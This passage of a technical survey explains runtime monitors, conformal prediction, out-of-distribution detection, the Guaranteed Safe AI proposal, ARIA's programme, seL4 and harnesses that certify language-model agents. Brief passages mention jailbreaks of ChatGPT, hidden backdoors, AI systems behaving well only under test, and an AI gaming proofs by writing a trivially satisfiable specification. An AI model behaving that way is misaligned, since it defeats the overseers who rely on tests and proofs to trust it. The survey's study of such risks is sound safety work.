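- x_new = x_old + f t
- 0 ≤ t ≤ ε, with x_old and x_new both at least 0,

where t is the time between the two measurements. A computer can check these very quickly, because the prover has already dealt with the differential equations.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the tank starts in a safe state and every pair of consecutive measurements passes, every measured state is safe. If the model could have produced each step, it could have produced the whole history, and the original proof covers every such history.

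This theorem doesn't cover the next step. Suppose the tank can hold 100 litres and now contains 99, and the controller acts every 2 seconds. The controller may then choose an inflow of 0.5 litres per second, which would fill the tank exactly by the next measurement. If a broken valve lets in an extra litre per second, 2 litres would overflow before the monitor could detect the fault.

ModelPlex therefore adds a prediction monitor, which assumes that the real flow differs from the model's by at most δ. It rejects any command that could cause an overflow under a deviation of up to δ. For δ = 0.1 the highest permitted flow is 0.4, and for δ = 1 the controller would have to drain the tank. Mitsch and Platzer state that no safety guarantee is possible if the deviation has no limit. The monitor thus replaces the assumption that the model is right with the weaker assumption that its error stays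 within δ between checks.

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extends the chain of proofs to the program that runs on the robot. The proofs still assume that the physical model is accurate, and verified monitors check this assumption during operation.

ModelPlex also lets quantities outside the model, such as the water's temperature, change freely. This is convenient for a tank, but a car that drives into a closed lane would pass every check because it still moves exactly as its equation predicts.

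### Conformal prediction

If the world model is a neural network, engineers usually can't derive how large its errors should be, but they can use conformal prediction to estimate this from past errors. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes a version in which engineers hold some cases out of training and record the model's error on each.

Suppose there are 99 such cases, and the threshold is the 90th smallest error. The theorem assumes exchangeability, which means that all possible orders of the 99 old cases and the new one are equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it falls within the threshold with probability 90%. In general, if C(X) is the set of outcomes within the threshold for input X, the true outcome Y satisfies

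P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

Here α is the permitted chance of a miss, 0.1 in the example. The theorem holds for any neural network, but C(X) is large if the network is bad.

A monitor can raise an alarm whenever the error exceeds the threshold. Its false-alarm rate is then at most α, but 99 past cases can't guarantee a rate below 1%. At ten checks per second, a 1% rate means one false alarm every ten seconds on average. Reducing this to one per hour takes at least 35,999 past cases. The theorem doesn't tell us how often the monitor will detect a real change, because it covers only the situation in which nothing has changed.

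The coverage is also an average over all conditions, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If it rains on one day in ten, 90% coverage might mean 95% on dry days and 45% on rainy ones.

Consecutive readings from a robot are rarely exchangeable, because each depends on the one before and conditions drift. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) proves a coverage bound for such data that subtracts three penalty terms from 1 − α. If these terms add up to 0.05, a 90% guarantee falls to 85%. Calculating the guarantee for a particular robot therefore requires knowing how large the terms are.

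Gibbs and Candès avoid assumptions about the data by adjusting the target after each observation:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)),

where err(t) is 1 if the last prediction set missed and 0 otherwise. Each miss makes the next set wider, and each success makes it slightly narrower. If α(t) falls below 0, the set includes every outcome and can't miss, so α(t) rises again. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty and must miss. So α(t) stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which limits how far misses can run ahead of their target. With α = 0.1 and their step size of γ = 0.005, the miss rate over T steps differs from 10% by at most 181/T. After 1,000 steps it could still be 28%, and it takes 18,100 steps to come within one percentage point.

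In tests on share prices, the adaptive sets stayed close to 90% coverage through the 2008 financial crisis, while fixed sets failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. But the guarantee applies only to the long-run average, so a method could also satisfy it by giving a set of all possible values nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time.

The adaptive version also makes a poor alarm. If a car moves from a dry road to an icy one and stays there, its prediction errors grow and the alarm sounds. Then the sets widen until only 10% of errors exceed them, and the alarm rate returns to normal although the road is still icy. An engineer would do better to monitor the width of the sets.

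Tight control of the average error makes coverage at individual steps less accurate, even when nothing changes. Over a million steps, an ideal predictor's number of misses would typically differ from 100,000 by about 300 by chance. The adaptive method allows a difference of at most 181, so it has to adjust its sets to offset chance variation. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, found that a method can guarantee that the average error shrinks like 1/√T on any data and still match ordinary conformal prediction, up to a constant factor, when the data are well behaved. Guaranteeing any faster rate makes coverage at individual steps less accurate.

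Later methods respond faster. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds coverage over shorter periods if the errors are smoothly distributed. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises past predictions, but its coverage theorem still applies to the long run.

### When unfamiliar inputs cannot be recognised

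An out-of-distribution detector is meant to recognise inputs that come from a different source than its training data. This is difficult because the detector trains only on normal examples. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* when an algorithm, given enough normal examples, can get as close as desired to the lowest possible error rate.

Suppose that pictures of black ice look exactly like a fifth of the pictures of wet road. A detector that flags these pictures is wrong about a fifth of wet roads, and one that accepts them is wrong about all the ice. Flagging them makes fewer mistakes only if ice makes up more than a sixth of all pictures. The training data contain no ice, so they can't show which rule to use, however many pictures they include. Fang and colleagues prove that detection isn't learnable whenever normal and unfamiliar inputs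 overlap in this way and nobody knows how common the unfamiliar ones are.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that detection can be impossible even when normal and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. However many normal examples the detector has, there are gaps between them, and the unfamiliar inputs might lie in those gaps.

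A detector can learn to tell normal inputs from unfamiliar ones if the two are always at least a known distance τ apart. It can then accept an input only if it is closer than τ to a normal training example. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer normal ones as examples accumulate. But if an input consists of ten numbers and normal inputs fill a range of 10τ in each, it takes at least 3.9 billion examples to put every normal input within τ of one.

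Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that when the two kinds of input don't overlap, detection is learnable if the probability density of either kind is smooth enough. Fang and colleagues show that for detectors built from standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Their longer paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), finds similar limits for another common measure of success and concludes that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

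*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many practical detectors don't address this question. They check whether an input produces unusual features inside a network or a low-confidence answer. If the network confidently mistakes an overturned lorry for a bridge, a detector based on confidence raises no alarm. *CORE* (2026) describes the same weakness and adds that detectors which measure distances between features can fail in ways that depend on the network's design.

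### Surprise in learned world models

A monitor can compare a world model's predictions with sensor readings. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to reject faulty sensors. The agent predicts its latent state from memory, then updates the prediction with new readings. Surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the updated estimate and the prediction.

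If the agent has several sensors, it measures how surprising each sensor's readings are on their own. It then switches the sensors off one by one, starting with the most surprising, and uses the combination with the lowest surprise. In a driving simulator with up to five faulty sensors and always at least one working sensor, this method scored higher than the alternatives as faults accumulated.

An agent with only one camera instead checks how well the world model can reconstruct each image. If the reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above its normal average, the agent tries to clean up the image. If that fails, it ignores the image and relies on its own predictions. These predictions become less accurate the longer the camera is unusable.

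Zollicoffer and colleagues report driving scores but not detection or false-alarm rates. If errors in normal operation followed a bell curve, a threshold of five standard deviations would cause one false alarm in about 3.5 million images, or one every four days at ten images per second. If the distribution could have any shape, the rate could be as high as one in 26 images.

The supplement to *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* compares surprise with a classifier trained on 200,000 examples, with and without random (Gaussian) noise, to reject bad images. These are the average driving scores when three quarters of the images were corrupted.

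| Fault | Trained classifier | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 572 | 242 |
| Blocked areas | 484 | 276 |
| Colour fringes | −188 | 106 |
| Jitter in brightness and contrast | −466 | 72 |
| Glare | −578 | 100 |

Although the scores varied widely around these averages, the classifier was clearly better on the fault it had trained for and on blocked areas, and much worse on the other three. Surprise scored moderately on all five, which is more useful when nobody knows what will go wrong.

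An agent can't tell from surprise alone whether a sensor has broken or the world has changed. When a lane closes, for example, the camera that shows the cones may give the most surprising readings, and an agent that prefers the least surprising combination of sensors would switch that camera off.

### Changes the sensors do not register

When the camera places the car 30 cm too far to the right, the car settles 40 cm left of the middle, and the error is hard to detect. At b = 1, each new reading is only 6 cm lower than the steering equation predicts from the previous one, so a monitor that allows for gusts pushing the car up to 10 cm raises no alarm on a calm day.

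Averaging many readings would reveal the 6 cm. But an accurate camera would produce exactly the same readings if a steady crosswind pushed the car 6 cm per step, and in that case the car would be only 10 cm from the middle. A monitor that uses only the camera readings and the steering commands can't tell these cases apart, so the car needs another source of information, such as satellite positioning. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems that can't measure everything, but a monitor can allow for a sensor error only if the designers have specified a limit on its size.

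Some changes can be detected only when the system acts. On ice with b = 0.2, the reading differs from the prediction by 0.632 times the distance from the middle. With the same 10 cm allowance and no wind, the monitor detects nothing until the car is 16 cm from the middle.

### Alarms that come too late

At 16 cm, the car can still recover with stronger steering. If it is 60 cm out when it reaches the ice, the monitor detects the problem at the next step, which is as early as possible. But with steering limited to 0.5, no controller can bring the car back from beyond 50 cm at this grip. Only a lower speed or a more central position beforehand would have helped.

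Monitoring random events requires a trade-off between speed and reliability. Suppose wear raises the warehouse robot's rate of dropped boxes from 20% to 40%.

| Alarm rule | False-alarm rate at 20% | Detection rate at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more drops in 10 carries | 3.3% | 37% |
| 31 or more drops in 100 carries | 0.6% | 98% |

The longer test is much better in both respects, but a worn robot drops about 40 boxes during it. That may be acceptable for boxes, but not if each event injures someone. If the first event is irreversible, as in "Heaven or Hell", counting events can't help.

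### When the fallback fails too

The baseline rule u = −0.79x is itself unstable on ice. If the decision module hands control to it at 42 cm, as the dry-road calculation requires, the car leaves its lane 18 steps later. A fallback with a gain of 2 would work on both dry and icy roads, but not if the steering acts one step late.

The fallback may also share parts with the system it is supposed to replace. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. If an operating system crash also stops the decision module or the safety controller, the guarantee no longer holds.

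Shared sensors cause similar problems. In one of Zollicoffer and colleagues' simulations, a car met an unfamiliar event that called for pulling over or taking another route. Without any special response, it failed every time. When it was required to pull over or reroute, it still failed in 63% of cases, because the unfamiliar images had corrupted its latent state, the estimate of its surroundings that it needed to carry out the response. Rejecting surprising images reduced the failure rate to 8%.

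Whether a fallback works also depends on the surroundings. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground by rolling and then pulling up, which requires clear air above. A driverless car usually falls back on stopping, which works on a quiet street but not on a level crossing or in a freeway lane without a shoulder. In 2025, a stationary Waymo in such a lane contributed to a crash.

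Designers can allow for this by treating a state as recoverable only if the system can reach a safe place to stop. A car approaching a long bridge without a shoulder would then check its sensors and brakes before driving onto it, and wait or take another road if either might be faulty. This requires a map or a sensor that shows where stopping is safe, and a map can be out of date.

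## Guarantees for general-purpose AI systems

Monitors and fallbacks protect machines that do one job. A language model, a neural network that produces text, can also work as an agent that writes programs, sends emails and places orders, so its environment includes computers, markets and people. Developers mostly judge such systems by testing them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that the most dangerous ones should require something closer to a proof.

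### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. The world model describes what would happen if the AI gave a particular output. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for example by limiting the probability that someone is harmed. The verifier tries to prove that the AI, or a single output from it, meets the specification according to the world model.

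This has the same form as the verification theorems in the first section, with the world model as the assumption φ and the specification as the requirement ψ. It is also meant for AI systems whose internal workings nobody understands, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect.

For a driverless car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a full set of driving rules for the scenarios the designers have listed, and a smaller set of core safety rules for everything else. A backup system would enforce the core rules, and its proof would use a world model with weaker assumptions.

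They grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone managed to build it.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. The assumptions are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have written |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
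| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification holds in every possible world |

One system can mix levels, with a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it. Most learned world models that robots plan with are at level 1. The no-regret bound for the warehouse robot comes close to level 5 because it holds for any sequence of delays, but it guarantees very little.

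Specifications and verifiers have similar scales. The verifier scale runs from 0 to 10, with ordinary tests near the bottom. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees require at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not covered. At level 9 it proves an upper bound on the probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read.

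### Why testing is not enough

Tests can find faults, but finding none proves little. Testers spent months on ChatGPT, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. A system that can tell a test from real use might behave well only during the test.

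A proof covers every input, so a system can't pass by recognising its examiners. But the proof still depends on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a system provably meets its specification in the model for n steps. Then it meets the specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

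For ε = 0.001, the guaranteed probability is 99% over 10 steps but only 37% over 1,000. One suggested remedy is to approve an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. The proposal also includes a monitor that checks for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup system to take over.

Finding ε is the difficult part. Engineers can estimate it for errors they have measured, but they have no data on conditions nobody anticipated.

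### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas the worst AI threats involve bodies, minds and societies that nobody can model precisely. Dickson cites the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the lander's software, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would only reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

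Biology is much harder to model. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the virus in a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require accurate starting data. A Google team collected 1.4 petabytes of data to map a millionth of a human brain, so mapping a whole brain at the same resolution would produce about 1.4 million petabytes. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, also describes this kind of modelling as far beyond current science.

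A reply published alongside Dickson's essay objects that the actual proposal is narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain known pathogens. Such a machine only has to compare each order with a list, which doesn't require a model of the body. But their paper also proposes an AI that verifies, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a limit. Dickson's objection applies to that version, because a list gives no protection against a pathogen that isn't on it.

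Supporters also answer that a model can be conservative instead of exact. Dalrymple and colleagues would represent people by a set of possible behaviours and require the proof to hold for every one, much as robust control does with a set of models. The drawback is also the same. If pedestrians may do anything at all, no moving car can be proved safe, and if a chatbot's readers may do anything with its answers, hardly any answer can be. The designers therefore have to exclude some behaviour, and the guarantee then depends on people not behaving that way.

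Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI that is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world, so good enough world models must be possible. But the AI's model might not be good enough for a guarantee, which has to cover everything the AI might do, whereas a dangerous AI needs only one plan that works. The model might also be a level 1 model that no expert can audit.

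Their better argument is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators and outside experts can then challenge specific assumptions, though making them explicit doesn't show that they are true.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a guarantee. Dickson thinks supporters are hoping for failure rates of 0%, but the 2024 definition also allows an upper bound on the probability of harm. Dickson would accept rough estimates from formal models, but finds an estimate that a DNA machine makes a pathogen 1% of the time much less interesting than a guarantee that it never does.

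### Specifying harm

A verifier with a perfect world model would still need a definition of which outcomes are bad. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the recipient, and people disagree about borderline cases. The designers could instead forbid advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

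A measurable substitute for harm, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well until an AI starts optimising for it. Dickson adds that a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people, so a specification against misinformation can't just require that every statement be true.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that other approaches to AI safety also require people to state what they want. They suggest starting with properties that are easy to write down, such as that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials. It can also help to specify the whole system instead of its parts. For example, "the car does not hit anyone" is fairly easy to define mathematically, while nobody can define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in every image.

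These replies work for narrow tasks. Neither of them gives a specification for a general assistant that answers questions on any subject.

### ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, is spending £59m on this approach. When the programme started in 2024, with Dalrymple as its director, it aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

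ARIA has since cancelled the programme's £18m award for developing specialised machine learning and moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency did so because general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably soon acquire the necessary skills anyway. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

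ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on machines and physical processes. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page explains that the programme had relied on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which proved false. A gatekeeper offers no protection when people can use the AI without going through it.

The programme now focuses on cybersecurity and will end in 2027. Eight projects share £22m, and their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In a further call for proposals, ARIA asks for machine-checked proofs of security "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group of testers attacks each verified system.

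For now, the programme will mostly test the idea on software, where the objections about modelling are weakest. ARIA doesn't say that the physical world proved too hard to model, and Ammann still wants to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. The existing physical projects will also run to completion. One of them, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes.

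### The cost of a proof

Until recently, proofs took too much work to be practical for most software. According to Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. That is about 340 lines per person per year.

AI has changed this quickly. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, on which off-the-shelf models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, which people had expected to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the agents proved 30,300 theorems along the way and wrote 13 million lines in the proof language Lean.

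Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that AI agents at the company Axiom Math have translated an entire mathematical reference work, the Stacks Project, which is about 7,654 pages long, into about 16 million lines of checked code.

So the effort that proofs require is no longer a strong general objection to them, though it still matters for some problems. For example, every known method for checking certain Lyapunov functions for neural-network controllers takes exponential time in the worst case. Making proofs easier to produce also does not make a world model accurate.

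Mathematics avoids this last problem because its theorems aren't about the physical world. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A reader who trusts Lean can ignore almost all of the proof's 13 million lines and check only that the code states the theorem correctly and makes no extra assumptions. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and leaves no step unproved.

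Even if AI agents quickly proved that a car's steering rule was stable, somebody would still have to compare the world model with real roads, because the proof would not keep the car in its lane on ice.

Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. Dalrymple points out that it is much harder for an AI to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But an AI that also writes the specification could choose one that is easy to satisfy but useless.

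In 2024, Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but thought the greatest difficulties lay in modelling and specification, where major help would come only with superintelligence. These results fit that view, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 don't test the prediction about superintelligence.

Dickson also asked how anyone could know that a proof describes a particular machine. An inspector might have to take the machine apart to find out, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it. Ammann now lists this among the programme's open problems.

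### Software and the seL4 kernel

Software is the best case for these methods because much of a program's environment is formal. The programming language has exact rules, the processor has a documented set of instructions, and every input is a string of bits. If an AI translates a program from C into Rust, for example, the specification can require both programs to behave the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the world model then consists only of limits on the inputs and a description of what an attacker can do.

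A kernel is the central part of an operating system, which controls the memory and decides what each program may use. The main theorem about seL4 is a refinement proof:

behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours that the specification allows.

The code never causes an event that the specification doesn't allow, such as a crash or a write to the wrong part of memory. Later proofs use the specification to show that, in a correctly set up system, one program can't change another's data without permission, and can't read it through the channels that the model includes.

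All of this assumes that the hardware behaves as the model describes, that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, and that devices that can write directly to memory are switched off or trusted. The proofs also don't cover the programs that run on the kernel, so an AI agent with permission to send emails can send harmful ones even from a perfectly verified computer. This is one reason the speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

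The original proof about reading data has a well-known gap. Its hardware model has no variable for time, so the theorem doesn't cover leaks through timing. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, which it can read much faster than main memory. If two programs share a cache, one can time its own memory accesses to work out which parts the other has used. This may reveal a secret, such as an encryption key, even though the first program never reads the other's memory. Spectre, a family of attacks published in 2018, exploits this kind of timing difference on ordinary processors.

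The seL4 developers list timing among the things their proof leaves out. An operating system can reduce information leaks through timing by giving each program its own part of the cache, or by clearing the cache whenever it switches programs. Proving that this works requires a more detailed model of the processor, and manufacturers don't publish every detail that affects timing. So even in software, the most favourable case, the model can leave out something that matters.

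Verification still made these systems much harder to attack. From 2012 to 2017, the American defence research agency DARPA ran a programme that built verified flight software, including some for a crewed helicopter. According to Ammann, expert attackers could not break into it.

### Certifying language-model agents

Language models are far too large for a line-by-line proof like seL4's, so Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, certify the software around the model instead. The language model proposes an action, such as a payment or a change to a file. A program called the harness then accepts, rewrites, delays or blocks it. The outside world may then respond in several ways.

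Let x be the current state, P(x) the set of proposals that the language model might make there, and C a set of acceptable states. The harness can keep the system in C for one more step if

for every proposal a in P(x), there is an intervention u such that, for every disturbance d, the next state is in C.

To find the states from which the harness can keep the system safe forever, we start with all the acceptable states and remove those that fail this test. Removing them may make other states fail, so we repeat the test until nothing changes. This is similar to finding the recoverable region in the Simplex architecture.

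This proof doesn't require the language model to be reliable or well-intentioned, as long as P(x) includes everything the model might propose. But the harness may need to keep a record of what has happened. Suppose an agent proposes to pay a bill that is due today. The harness must allow the payment if nobody has paid the bill yet, but block it if an earlier payment succeeded and the confirmation got lost. If the harness's only information is that there is no confirmation, it can't distinguish these cases, and neither allowing nor blocking the payment is safe in both.

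Zhong and Zhu prove that a harness without memory can guarantee safety exactly when, for every combination of observation and proposal, at least one intervention is safe in all the situations that are still possible. Asking the bank first would be such an intervention if the harness had time to do it.

The proposal itself can also provide information. If the agent offers to "try the payment again" only after a payment has failed, the harness can safely accept. But this assumes the language model always behaves this way, and the model could make the same proposal after a successful payment.

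A harness can stay safe by blocking everything, so Zhong and Zhu require a separate proof that the agent will finish its task. In tests with real language models, they observed the failures their theory predicts when they removed some of the harness's information or limited what it could do.

The theory handles omitted failure modes by assuming there are none. It requires the designers to keep every relevant piece of history, or to replace it with a wider set of possibilities that is sure to include the truth, and all the guarantees are "relative to this model". Suppose a payment service also passes customers' addresses to advertisers, and the designers don't know this. The harness would approve the payment, and the proof would not reveal the disclosure. ARIA also funds a project at Oxford on the formal certification of AI agents, under a theory programme that likewise aims for models wide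 enough to include the truth.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sets out a research agenda for certificates that change as the agent learns. The agent would learn a world model that a verifier can analyse, and keep estimating how far the model differs from reality in each region. When conditions change, a language model would write a new world model as a short program, and the verifier would check it and report any counterexamples.

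In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and finds a shortcut that it has rarely used. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts that the robot has never encountered drive there. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified because the robot has too little data about it, even if nobody has thought of forklifts.

The method works only for risks that show up as a lack of data. If a forklift starts using the main corridor, where the robot has made thousands of safe trips, the route will still be certified when the robot first encounters the forklift.
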